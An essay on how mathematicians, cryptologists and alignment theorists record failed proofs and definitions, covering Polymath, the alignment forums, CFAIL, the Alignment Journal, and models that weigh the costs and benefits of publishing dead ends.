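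The collection has evidence for both public and private notes. Philippe Michel and three colleagues had found a technical improvement to part of Zhang's argument. Michel thinks that without an open project to give it to, they would never have dared to make it public and would most likely have forgotten it. Maynard, however, needed only private notes for his breakthrough. He was going back over a stalled attempt of his own from several months earlier when he saw how to overcome the obstacles. Somebody else might have seen the solution sooner if he had published his notes, but there is no way to tell, and Tao was independently reaching similar conclusions.

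Tao's evidence suggests that the project did not scare others away from the subject. In the months after Zhang's paper, at least six preprints from outside the project improved his result in other ways, and research sped up further after Maynard's paper. Some people had objected that such a prominent project would drive others away, as Thurston believed his theorems had done.

### Keeping up with the comments

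At its busiest, the prime gaps project received about fifty comments a day. Emmanuel Kowalski, who already knew much of the mathematics, found that following an open discussion took a kind of concentration he could rarely sustain for more than a few days. Barany quotes a participant in the first project who found it "awfully tough to keep up with a certain pair of powerhouses", meaning Gowers and Tao.

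Newcomers managed best when they didn't have to read everything. One part of the prime gaps problem was to find a list of whole numbers that met a simple condition and spanned the shortest possible range. Sutherland and Wouter Castryck could work on that by computer without first mastering Zhang's paper. Harcos did try to read every post, and as a slow, careful reader he helped by checking other people's arguments.

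The organizers also worked hard to keep the discussion orderly. According to Barany, Gowers numbered the comments in the first project so that people could refer to them. When the discussion split into several threads, each began at a new multiple of 100 so that no two comments had the same number. Participants wrote summaries, and after a poll Gowers let people reply directly to a comment. The later rules added a separate discussion thread where casual readers could catch up, and a wiki for settled knowledge. In Barany's judgment, though, Gowers and Tao largely solved the problem of spotting good ideas by continuing to comment on what seemed important. Both are Fields medalists, and few fields can count on researchers of that standing to read every comment.

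Voting worked less well on the polymath blog, where readers could mark a comment as "Useful" or "Needs Work", partly to flag arguments with gaps. Jason Dyer complained on The polymath blog (2009) that the votes seemed arbitrary and might discourage the half-formed ideas the project depended on. Another reader pointed out that six votes mean little if 150 people have read the comment. Tao agreed that people were also using the thumb icons to show what they liked, and replaced them with a tick and a cross.

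Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, tested whether algorithms and graduate students in applied mathematics could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. They found the task hard, though their best algorithms beat simple baselines and did about as well as the students. The text of a comment was a better guide than the reactions to it, so a reader who skims for the most discussed comments may well miss the one that ended an approach.

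Comment threads are easier to search if somebody labels the comments afterwards. *CrowdMath* (2026) is a dataset from an open research programme, modelled on Polymath, that MIT PRIMES and the Art of Problem Solving launched in 2016. Its labels separate finished proofs from partial progress, useful questions and claimed proofs with a significant error, and also mark posts that identify errors. A reader could use them to find every failed proof of a given result together with the objection to it, which is nearly impossible in an ordinary comment thread.

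### The alignment forums

Theoretical alignment researchers publish much of their work on sites that resemble the Polymath blogs but have no shared problem or leader. MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2015 for technical posts on agent foundations. In 2018 the Alignment Forum replaced it and took over its posts. The team that runs LessWrong, a much broader discussion site, also runs the Alignment Forum. Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where other people can comment.

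Authors can post a failure on these sites quickly, because a comment or a "quick take" needs no introduction or list of references. Many longer posts begin with an "epistemic status", a line about how far readers should trust what follows. For example, an author might write that they spent one afternoon on the idea and haven't checked the second lemma. Authors can also add a correction at the top of a post at any time, as Wentworth and Lorell did with their false proof about natural latents.

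Other features help readers filter posts and comments. Votes affect how prominently a post appears, and votes from established users can count for more. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can upvote a useful one even if they think it is wrong. Moderators check newcomers' first contributions and choose a few posts to promote to a wider audience. Membership of the Alignment Forum is a stricter filter, but it excludes outsiders who might benefit if an expert told them why their idea fails.

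In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators adopted rules on AI-written posts because they were receiving more and more of them. Writers could use AI as an assistant, but they had to add significant value, vouch for everything in the post, and leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guide, the moderators suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words.

Those rules suit prose, where a fluent paragraph can hide a mistake that a human reader has to find. They fit formal mathematics less well, because Lean can check a proof, such as Lorell's, that its author hasn't studied closely. No program can check a 20-page account of an AI system's failed proof attempts, and the author may not be able to say whether the difficulties were in the problem or in the model.

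### What the forums lose

The reason a proposal fails often appears in a comment, as it did with Gillen and Harwood's inequality, but someone who arrives two years later may read only the post. For instance, anyone who reads Matolcsi's posts without Christiano's reply will learn about a plan that ARC has since revised.

Searching doesn't reliably solve this, even for finished results. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write that Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganized sources. Mathematicians have wasted effort on some that others had already solved. One solution was in a paper whose title indicated little more than that the problem was Erdős's. At the end of October 2025, an online index listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open, but Sawhney and Sellke say "open" roughly means that at least one professional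 had searched the internet for a solution and not found it. With GPT-5's help, they found published solutions to ten problems that the index hadn't marked as solved, and noteworthy partial progress on ten more.

If published theorems are this hard to find, a failed definition in a comment must be even harder to find. Its author may have used different words for the same idea, or never named it. Language models should help here too, since they can match descriptions of the same idea that share no keywords. But they can return an old post without the comment that refuted it.

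Readers may also mistake popularity for correctness. A clearly written post on a fashionable question will get votes from people who enjoyed it and didn't check the algebra. Weeks passed before anyone reported the mistake in the false proof about natural latents. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because a careful report of a failed lemma may interest only five people. Letting readers vote separately on whether they agree doesn't solve this unless they have checked the argument.

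Many authors never mark a post as superseded. They may have changed jobs, forgotten the post, or lost confidence in the idea so gradually that there was never an obvious time to say so. Gowers wanted to write a proper closing post for his project but still hadn't done so when Pudlák's email arrived. LessWrong runs an annual review in which readers reconsider posts that are at least a year old, but they are most likely to revisit the posts they remember. An obscure definition that its author quietly dropped will probably stay unmarked.

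### Reaching a few people quickly

A defender of informal posting could accept all this and reply that most failed formalizations have a very small audience. Perhaps ten people are working on a given definition at any time. If they all read the forum, a short post reaches them the same day, and it doesn't matter much that nobody can find it in 2035, because the definition may be obsolete by then. A journal article would be easier to find but might appear after all ten had repeated the mistake.

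In each of the best cases on record, somebody was already working on the problem or at least following it closely. Pudlák could correct Gowers because Gowers had described a half-finished idea in public. A prizewinner in ARC's contest got part of his idea from an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. Maynard valued rough suggestions because others could use them immediately.

The defence is weaker for people who join the field later. A student who takes up corrigibility next year may propose a definition that was refuted on the forum before they started reading it. Polymath's organizers dealt with this problem by having participants argue in the comments, where mistakes were welcome, and put the bibliography, finished arguments and open problems on a wiki. LessWrong also has wiki pages, but no rule requires anyone to record there which definitions have failed and why.

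Recording a single failed definition would take little extra work. The author, or the reader who found the counterexample, could add one line to the top of the post and one to a shared page on the topic, with a link to the comment that explains the problem. Stalled programmes are harder to record, because somebody has to reconstruct months of discussion. Although the prime gaps group had every argument in its blog posts and comments, its first full write-up took several months and ran to 163 pages. The group had a theorem to publish at the end, so its members had much more reason to make the effort than the members of a stalled project do.

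## Venues that ask for failures: CFAIL and the Alignment Journal

Researchers might write up a stalled project if a respectable venue would publish it. Cryptologists have had such a venue since 2019, the Conference for Failed Approaches and Insightful Losses in Cryptology (CFAIL). Alignment researchers got something similar in October 2026, when the Alignment Journal opened for submissions. CFAIL is open to almost any instructive failure. The journal has much stricter standards but offers a thorough review and a permanent place in the literature.

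### A paper with nowhere to go

CFAIL grew out of research on program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can learn anything useful from its code. Allison Bishop, then at Columbia University, and several colleagues had fallen short of their goal and wrote a paper about what they had learned, *In Pursuit of Clarity in Obfuscation*. According to Columbia University's *When Does Failure Become a Good Thing?*, they couldn't submit the paper to a conference because its topic wasn't standard, so Bishop and two PhD students, Luke Kowalczyk and Kevin Shi, started their own conference.

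Cryptology conferences usually want a new theorem, a new algorithm or a successful attack. According to the Columbia article, researchers who achieve only part of an ambitious goal typically present that part as if it had been their goal from the start.

Boaz Barak (2019), a theoretical computer scientist, posted CFAIL's first call for papers on a blog and thought other areas of his field should copy the idea. A mathematician commented that it resembled *Rejecta Mathematica* and got the reply "Didn't know of this", which suggests that venues for failures can be hard to find.

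### Definitions that fail in cryptology

Barak had worked on a famous failed formalization himself. The natural definition of perfect obfuscation is that you can learn nothing from the rewritten code that you couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of your choice. In 2001 he and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

The core of the argument uses only two programs. The first contains a long random password and a long random secret. It outputs the secret if you type the password, and 0 otherwise. The second takes another program as its input, runs it on the same password, and outputs 1 if the result is the secret.

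Someone who can only type inputs into the first program will never guess the password, so they can't tell the program from one that always outputs 0. But someone who has the first program's code, however scrambled, can feed it to the second program and get a 1. The code therefore reveals something that the program's behaviour doesn't. With some further work, the two programs can be combined into one.

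Like the 2015 corrigibility paper, "On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" published a definition along with a proof that it fails. It also suggested a weaker definition, under which nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. Cryptologists found the first candidate method for scrambling programs this way in 2013, and in 2020 three researchers showed how to do it from assumptions that most of the field trusts.

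A definition can also be achievable but omit something its users need. The one-time pad encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length, and anyone who intercepts the result provably learns nothing about the message except its length. Suppose the message tells a bank to pay $100. In the usual computer encoding, the characters 1 and 9 differ by a single bit, so an attacker who knows where the amount appears can flip that bit in the encrypted message, and the bank will pay $900. The proof of secrecy is correct, but the bank also needed protection against tampering, which requires a separate definition.

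An AI that misleads people without ever outputting a false sentence fails in the same way, so cryptology is a closer comparison for agent foundations than psychology or chemistry. But cryptologists can often show that a definition was inadequate by attacking a real system that meets it, whereas nobody can yet test a definition of corrigibility on the powerful agents it was written for.

### What the conference invites

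The third CFail conference (2021) called for "currently unsuccessful but insightful attempts" to prove or disprove a conjecture, break or design an algorithm, or formulate a new security definition, among other things. It also invited people to describe the series of failures that led to a success. The call covers at least three kinds of dead end: counterexamples, failed definitions and stalled proofs.

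Authors had to send only three pages, in any legible format, and the programme committee didn't promise to read all of them. It judged submissions on clear writing, educational value and whether the lessons applied more widely. A paper could therefore get in without settling whether its conjecture was true, as long as other people could learn from the attempt. A diary of eight months of algebra would probably not get in, because the author has to find the lesson before submitting.

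The 2021 conference had no formal proceedings. The organizers put accepted abstracts online and let people submit work they had published elsewhere, provided they rewrote it to suit the theme. This made submission easy but gave authors little to show a hiring committee. The organizers therefore arranged for *The Computer Journal* to invite full papers based on eligible abstracts. Ashur and Mitchell (2023), in *Special Issue on Failed Approaches and Insightful Losses in Cryptology*, explain that the aim was to fit the conference better to academic incentives, which push researchers towards safe, incremental topics. The special issue appeared in June 2023, nearly two years after the conference, which is a long delay for researchers who might otherwise repeat one of the failures.

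### A list of attacks that didn't work

Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny's *How to not break SIDH*, from the first CFAIL conference, shows what a good report of failure can and can't do. SIDH was a method for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper had a quantum computer. Each person takes a secret walk through a huge network of elliptic curves, which are curves with a rule for adding their points. Each then publishes the curve where the walk ended and the points on it to which the walk carried certain agreed points. The other person needs these published points to finish the exchange.

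An attacker wants to reconstruct one of the walks. Martindale and Panny went through several attacks that a newcomer would naturally try and explained why each seemed to fail, to save other people time. One is interpolation, the method by which two points determine a line and three determine a parabola. The published points determine the secret walk in the same way. But even in the smallest version proposed for practical use, the formula for Alice's walk has degree 2²¹⁶, or about 10⁶⁵, so nobody could write it out.

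According to CFAIL's home page, a failure to break a system "is a positive result for its security", but in this case the failure was weak evidence of security. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the extra points to recover a secret key for that smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They moved the problem from curves to two-dimensional surfaces instead of interpolating. A theorem from 1997 then let them check guesses about the walk one step at a time.

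Martindale and Panny's explanation of why interpolation fails is still correct, but a reader who took their list as reassurance that the extra points were harmless would have been badly wrong. Both later co-wrote a paper that broke SIDH, so they evidently didn't take it that way. It's hard to say how much the list helped them or anyone else, but it did at least separate the attacks that ignored the extra points from those that tried to use them.

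### Seven papers and a few theme songs

The first CFAIL had a full day of talks and seven papers, none previously published. Bishop told Columbia that people fear looking stupid if they are open about failure, but that the speakers were some of the most creative and bold people she knew in the field. The audience started working on some of the open problems during the sessions. These are an organizer's impressions of a group that chose to attend, so they don't show how a hiring committee would react.

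That year the organizers also gave a "Failure to Publish" award to Victor Miller, who had found the first fast way to compute pairings, functions that combine two points on an elliptic curve into a number. Referees had rejected the paper, but cryptologists cited it for years as an "unpublished manuscript" and a branch of the subject grew out of it. Miller's algorithm worked, so the failure was in peer review, not the research. Any venue that relies on referees to decide which ideas matter could make the same mistake.

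CFAIL became an event attached to Crypto, one of the field's main conferences. It hosted Kaptchuk's invited talk, *Failed Approaches and Insightful Losses in Cryptology*, in 2024, and its home page lists a theme song for each year from 2021 to 2025. It is unclear whether it met in 2026. It has still lasted much longer than most experiments of this kind, probably because it requires little of authors and its audience already attends Crypto.

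### What the Alignment Journal wants

Alignment research has no large annual theory conference to attach such an event to, and the Alignment Journal follows a different model. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay. Eight senior editors decide what to accept, including Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents. ARC's Paul Christiano is one of the journal's advisers.

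In its September 2026 scope statement, the journal asks for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors welcome negative results and "would like more of them". Their examples include proofs that something can't be done, cases in which a supposed guarantee breaks down, rebuttals of earlier papers, and failed formalizations whose authors can explain what went wrong.

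These papers have to meet the same three criteria as any other. The first is correctness, which includes stating caveats as prominently as they deserve, in the abstract if necessary. The second is insight into how intelligent systems work, though the result needn't be strictly new. The third, value, is the hardest for a failure to meet. According to the Alignment Journal, there should be at least a few people in the field for whom a paper is "the most valuable thing to read now", so it isn't enough that somebody might find it useful one day.

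That policy is a sensible way to protect readers, but it fits poorly with one of the main reasons for recording failures. A failed definition that interests no one this year may save a student six months in 2030. The editors would send a paper about such a definition to a preprint server, or to a journal that checks only for correctness.

The journal requires a preprint of every submission, so a failure it rejects normally stays public. The requirement makes more work for somebody whose failure is currently a forum post, who has to turn it into a paper before an editor will look at it. The journal is also archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference, although it will consider a substantially extended version of a conference paper. CFAIL had no such restriction in 2021, so a cryptologist could present a failure there and still publish it elsewhere.

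### Which dead ends would get in

A counterexample to a claim that people rely on should easily meet the journal's value criterion. Gillen and Harwood's October 2025 counterexample to the resampling lemma was arguably the most valuable thing that anyone working on natural latents could read at the time. But they posted it as a comment, where the people who most needed it saw it. An article several months later would mainly have served newcomers, who count for less under the criterion. Filan's bottle cap example is too slight for its own paper, but the journal also accepts synthesis, so someone could use it in an article comparing how several definitions of optimization fail.

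Failed definitions are probably the best fit for these venues. The 2015 corrigibility paper would qualify, since it lists five desiderata, proves which ones it achieved, and explains the rest with examples. The impossibility theorem about the same desiderata would be an even more conventional submission.

A stalled proof is much less likely to be published. Harwood and Gillen could describe two failed approaches and a restricted case they had nearly proved, but they couldn't explain why the general proof was out of reach. If they had completed the restricted case, the journal might have accepted it, with the failed approaches reduced to a section near the end. That would fit the habit the Columbia article describes of presenting the smaller achievement as the purpose of the work. Gowers's lifting project would have had a better chance of publication after Pudlák's email, which gave a general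 reason for the failure.

The editors would usually reject accounts of abandoned programmes without review, since they expect to decline agenda and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Matolcsi's posts about ARC might well count as such an essay, because most of his objections were that nobody knew how to do something. A full account of MIRI's closed project would have a similar problem, since Soares couldn't say whether the theory or the execution was to blame.

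So the journal is most likely to publish the failures that are easiest to explain, which people already have the most reason to write up. CFAIL's rules suit stalled proofs better, and three pages is a more reasonable length for one. Neither venue has an obvious place for an honest account of a programme that ended for several reasons.

### Reviewer abstracts and paid reviews

The journal can add an expert's opinion to a published failure. A reviewer will write a second abstract for each published paper, describing its weaknesses and who should read it. Reviewers in a trial had instructions to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of just calling something weak.

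One abstract from that trial discusses a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would choose not to rewrite itself. Demski says that earlier proofs weren't entirely satisfying because they relied on strong assumptions, and offers a new attempt. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, praises the attempt but warns that its theorems also rely on strong assumptions and that some readers may find the proofs "anticlimactic". The abstract covers all this in a few paragraphs. For a negative result, a reviewer could say whether a counterexample refutes the whole conjecture or only one proof of it, which authors don't always make clear.

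Authors who can't accept the reviewer's wording may withdraw the paper, in which case nothing is published. There was very little such conflict in the trial, but the trial didn't include authors whose main result was a failure.

The Alignment Journal also pays its reviewers. Before the launch, its organizers proposed a base rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week a review arrives before the four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. At the base rate, a reviewer would earn $160 for a three-page counterexample and $900 for a 40-page record of a stalled proof. The organizers expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for an average paper, and pointed out that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Spending $3,000 would be worthwhile if a report of failure saved one researcher a month,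 but the journal would also have to pay for reviews of useless reports.

Paying reviewers doesn't guarantee that they will find mistakes. Gillen and Harwood read the resampling lemma closely but found its error only through a numerical search. A reviewer who had checked every line might still have recommended publishing the false lemma.

The journal also plans to name the papers it is reviewing, so that researchers can volunteer to review them. Anyone could then work out which papers it never published. The organizers recognized that this might deter authors, though most of the feedback they received was positive. The deterrent seems bigger for somebody reporting a failure, who would risk a public rejection as well.

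### Does theory have a publication bias?

Before the Alignment Journal launched, a reader asked whether it would accept experiments based on their design, before anyone knew the results. Psychologists already have such a scheme, and papers written under it report far fewer positive results. One organizer, speaking personally, thought it was probably a low priority. They presumed that foundational work was less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics, and asked to hear from anyone who thought publication bias was a serious problem in alignment research.

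They are right about theorems. But theorists also publish evidence that isn't proof, and they can select it just as psychologists can. Wentworth and Lorell did this with the numerical searches for their lemma. Their reason was innocent, but so is that of many psychologists who discard an experiment that seems to have gone wrong.

Presenting a partial success as the original goal causes a subtler bias. Suppose twenty researchers each try to prove that a training method is safe for every neural network. All of them fail, but each proves it for a simple case, such as single-layer networks, and publishes that result. Every paper is correct, but a funder who reads them sees twenty successes and may conclude that the general theorem is close, when the same work could equally be described as twenty failures to prove it.

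Nobody has measured how common this is in alignment theory, and doing so would be difficult because theorists don't register in advance what they hope to prove. The evidence from cryptology is only the impression of people who started a conference to deal with the problem. Still, the journal could address it with little effort by asking authors to add a sentence about what they first set out to prove, which its rule about prominent caveats already comes close to requiring.

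### Eight months for nine papers

The journal's founders had learned from an earlier attempt at peer review. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, met in Berkeley in August 2024 with about 120 people, and its organizers decided to publish proceedings. ILIAD (2025) reports that the first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, which the organizers called "silly". They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Keeping a consistent standard was harder than expected, and the work burdened organizers who had other priorities.

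For the second issue, the organizers aimed for two months and offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the reviewer abstract. This came to about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. The organizers couldn't tell whether the money or the conference deadline had made the difference.

Eight months is too slow for most failures in alignment theory. Readers refuted the resampling lemma in about eight weeks, and a commenter refuted Harwood and Gillen's later inequality in a few sentences. The journal's founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. Even then, the forums would still be the place to warn people quickly, and the journal could preserve the few failures that still matter after the discussion has ended.

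By early December 2026, the Alignment Journal had been open to all submissions for only about six weeks, so there is little evidence yet of what it will accept. It took submissions by invitation only in September, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. The first paper the journal then listed as under review is about how to control AI agents when the AI systems checking their work may also be misaligned, which doesn't look like a report of a failure. It is unclear whether anyone has submitted a failed formalization.

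## Duplicated effort against readers' time

The Alignment Journal rejects reports of failures that might not help anyone until 2030, because its readers have more useful things to read now. Whether that is right depends on how much time a report of failure saves and how much it takes to read. Nobody has measured either amount for alignment theory, but a simple calculation shows which quantities matter most.

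### When a write-up pays for itself

Suppose a failed attempt takes H hours, and its author spends another W hours writing it up. R people then read the report for m minutes each. If the report prevents k later attempts on average, it saves more time than it costs when

k × H > W + R × m/60.

In an invented example, an attempt takes 300 hours, writing it up takes 20, and 200 people each spend 15 minutes reading the report. Reading takes 50 hours in total, so the report takes 70 hours of people's time and breaks even if it prevents 70/300, or about 0.23, of an attempt. If researchers published many such reports, they would break even overall if about one in four saved somebody a full attempt.

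Changing only the number of readers gives these results:

| Readers | Total cost in hours | Attempts it must prevent | As a share of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.5 | 0.075 | 1 in 133 |
| 200 | 70 | 0.23 | 1 in 857 |
| 2,000 | 520 | 1.73 | 1 in 1,154 |

A large readership does no harm if about one reader in a thousand would otherwise have made the same attempt, but it wastes time if most readers are only curious. Suppose ten specialists each have a 5% chance of trying the failed idea. If they all read the report, it prevents half an attempt on average, which saves 150 hours and uses 22.5. Another 2,000 readers who would never have worked on the problem add 500 hours of reading without preventing any attempts.

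A clear title and opening sentence would let those 2,000 people stop after half a minute, which would cut their combined reading time to about 17 hours. Writers on the alignment forums can use the "epistemic status" line for this by saying who can skip the post.

Whether a report is worth writing also depends on the size of the field. Suppose three people would otherwise repeat the attempt over the next five years. Half of them learn about the failure by asking a colleague, and a third of the rest find the report. The report then prevents 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.5 attempts, well above the break-even point of 0.23. In a field so small that only one person would repeat the attempt, it prevents about 0.17, which is too few to justify the time of 200 readers. But such a field probably has fewer readers. With 50 readers, the break-even point falls to 0.11, and the report is again worth writing.

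In the example with three people, halving the reading time saves 25 hours, and doubling the chance that the right people find the report saves another 150. An author with an hour to spare should therefore probably spend it adding links from places where newcomers look rather than polishing the prose.

Whether publishing a failure saves time overall depends most on the kind of failure. A counterexample might take half an hour to write and three minutes to read. With 200 readers, it breaks even if one in 29 such counterexamples prevents a repeated attempt. A complete record of a stalled proof might take 60 hours to write and 90 minutes to read. With the same number of readers, it would have to prevent 1.2 attempts, and few failed lemmas attract that many people. A three-page summary of the same proof would be much easier to justify.

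This calculation gives a student's hour the same weight as an expert's. It also depends on writing taking a predictable time, but Matolcsi needed more than a year to finish his account of ARC. Finally, it counts a repeated attempt as worthless, although students often learn a subject by failing at it, and sometimes the next person succeeds.

### Discouraging someone who would have succeeded

A report of failure can deter someone who would have solved the problem. Let s be the chance that a prevented attempt would have succeeded, and let V be the value of success, measured in hours of other people's work. Preventing an attempt then saves H − sV hours instead of H.

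Suppose, again with invented figures, that a proof would be worth 3,000 hours and that 5% of the prevented attempts would have found it. Each prevented attempt now saves 300 − 150 = 150 hours, and the break-even point doubles to about 0.47. At a 10% chance of success, preventing an attempt saves nothing. Above 10%, the report does harm even if writing and reading it take no time, because it deters people from attempts that were worth making.

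If a counterexample has refuted a claim, s is zero, since nobody can prove a false statement. If a proof has only stalled, s is unknown and can change. Harwood and Gillen's two approaches to the natural latents conjecture failed in January 2026, but by August Lorell had proved the conjecture with AI models. A report on a stalled proof should therefore be dated and name the tools its author used, so later readers can judge whether the odds have improved.

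The calculation so far also leaves out readers who use the report to improve their own attempts. Suppose the report deters nobody from trying the problem, but shows one later researcher where the proof failed and raises their chance of success from 5% to 8%. That is worth 0.03 × 3,000 = 90 hours, more than the 70 the report took. An author who wants this result should describe the obstacle in detail and avoid guessing that the problem is hopeless.

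### Firms that hide their dead ends

Duplication is worse when researchers gain from each other's mistakes. The economics paper *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms competing to make a discovery, such as a new drug. Both start on a risky line of research that leads to either a large prize or a dead end, and either firm can switch to a safe line with a smaller but certain prize. On each line, only the first firm to succeed gets the prize. Each firm can see its rival's successes, for example through patents, but not what the rival is working on or whether it has hit a dead end.

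If the firms cooperated, both would stay on the risky line until one found out where it led and told the other, and then both would move to the safe line. A competing firm that finds a dead end moves to the safe line without telling anyone, because it has no competition there while its rival is still on the risky line. Akcigit and Liu call the rival's wasted work the dead-end inefficiency.

They also identify an early-switching inefficiency, which arises because firms draw conclusions from silence. A rival that has announced nothing may still be searching, or it may have found a dead end and left. It can only have found a dead end if the line is bad, so continued silence makes the line look worse. A firm that has found nothing itself believes after t months that the line is good with probability

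μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀)λt),

where μ₀ is the probability it started with and λ is the rival's monthly rate of discovery. In an example based on the drug industry, μ₀ is about 1/6 and the stronger firm's λ is 0.065. After 36 months of silence the weaker firm's estimate has fallen to about 6%, and it gives up. It does this even if the line is good and the stronger firm is still working on it.

In the same example, competing firms spend an average of $499 million on each risky drug they develop, compared with $382 million if they shared what they knew. Secrecy loses the two firms 12–13% of the value they could have produced together, nearly all of it through repeated dead ends. Akcigit and Liu warn that early switching would matter much more if the calculation, which counts only the firms' returns, also included the people waiting for the drug.

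The loss hardly depends on how much the firms gain by hiding their failures. Even if the safe line is worth only $1 after costs, they lose about $19 million, or 12%, because a firm that gets nothing for disclosing a failure will stay quiet to gain even a dollar.

For the same reason, the problem is cheap to solve, at least in the model. Akcigit and Liu propose that a firm pay its rival, through a third party, for reporting a dead end. When the safe line is worth $1, payments of 50 cents to the weaker firm and 20 cents to the stronger one recover the whole $19 million. When it is worth $10 million, payments of $4.7 million and $1.8 million recover $22 million. The weaker firm needs more because reporting brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line.

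Paying firms to disclose dead ends only works if they can prove they have found one. A drug company can show its toxicity data and a mathematician can show a counterexample, but someone with a stalled proof can show only that they stopped. Paying generously for that would encourage people to give up early.

### Alignment researchers are not drug companies

Akcigit and Liu give the example of Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for years. He released old papers every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his first proof, he refused to make the proof public in case somebody else repaired it and took the prize.

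Theoretical alignment research has some of this competition, since jobs and credit are scarce there too. But its researchers mostly want the problem solved, whoever solves it. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, offered strangers a bounty to prove their conjecture before they did. Few people in the field would be pleased to see a colleague waste a year, so the motive the model depends on is weak.

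The model's assumption that failures are invisible fits alignment theory better. Outsiders can't see what most alignment theorists are trying, and for several years MIRI deliberately hid both its work and its results. The model also assumes that a firm suddenly learns its line of research is worthless, which fits badly. Matolcsi spent 15 months at ARC and still wasn't sure.

The 12–13% figure therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the loss in alignment research. The mechanism behind it may still apply, because even an author with no motive to hide a failure has reason not to publish it if doing so takes 20 hours and brings nothing in return. A modest payment might get such failures published here as well.

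Researchers in a small field seem likely to abandon ideas early. A student who finds a promising definition from 2021 and no later work on it may wrongly conclude that people tried it and failed. The author could settle the question with a two-line note, even one without mathematics.

### Can a field share too much?

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers then gave up the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that the bacteria cause most ulcers. Palmer's negative result was careful, public and widely read, and it delayed research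 on ulcers by decades.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied how often this should happen. In an illustration of his model, ten doctors choose between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and nobody knows which. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that looks better, then reports the results to some of the others. If all ten doctors stop using the new drug, nobody learns any more about it.

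When ten doctors testing a new drug all see every result, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop it at once. If each hears from just two neighbours in a ring, only the unlucky doctor and those two see the bad results, and the other seven keep testing. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found in computer simulations that less informed groups can be more likely to settle on the right answer, though they take longer.

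*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2% when the better drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from sharing less, even with the original drugs. A hundred doctors who shared everything found the better drug 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while a hundred in a ring always found it but needed 1,977 rounds. Sharing less clearly helped only when the group was small, each round produced little data, and the drugs were almost equally effective.

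In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that maintaining a variety of approaches matters only for difficult problems. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for a good solution sometimes did better when their members had less information about each other.

Agent foundations closely matches the difficult case because it has few researchers and little evidence, and nobody can easily tell which of two definitions is more promising. But a valid counterexample, unlike the doctors' noisy results, isn't due to chance. The model does give reason for caution about publishing stalled proofs and abandoned programmes, where one person's failure could easily mislead everyone else.

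Even there, hiding the failure is a poor remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues note that a group can protect itself just as well if some members stubbornly keep testing the unpopular option, or if everybody demands more evidence before giving it up. An author can help by writing "two of us tried this for three weeks" instead of "this doesn't work", and a funder can help by continuing to pay one person to work on an approach most others have left.

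Sharing conclusions without the evidence can be worse than sharing everything. Zollman describes a game in which people take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag, then announcing whether they think it contains more red or more blue. The first person draws two red and one blue, and says "red". The second draws two blue and one red, but knows that the first saw at least two reds. The two draws combined must be either even or mostly red, so the second person also says "red". The third and fourth people each draw two blue and one red as well, but follow the others. All four have said "red", though between them they drew seven blue marbles and five red.

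In experiments where people take turns guessing which urn their marbles came from, each person sees one marble privately and hears the earlier guesses. A group can copy a wrong early guess even when pooling their marbles would have given the right answer. Researchers can abandon a direction in the same way when they see respected colleagues leave it but never hear why. Publishing the reasons lets others notice that, say, three of the four people who left had followed the first.

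A wrong report of failure is hard to take back once it has spread. Zollman's survey includes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which people pass on a correction only if they had picked up the mistake, so the correction spreads less widely. This could also happen when someone corrects a forum post in a late comment.

### Who pays and who gains

In the first example, the author spends 20 hours, the readers spend 50, and whoever avoids repeating the attempt saves 300. The author saves none of that time. They may not even get a citation, because a researcher who avoids a dead end usually doesn't write a paper about it.

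Zollman calls exploration a kind of public good because one person takes the risk of testing an option that may be worse, and the whole group learns from it. People left to themselves may therefore explore too little. Reporting a failed exploration takes more work after the interesting part is over.

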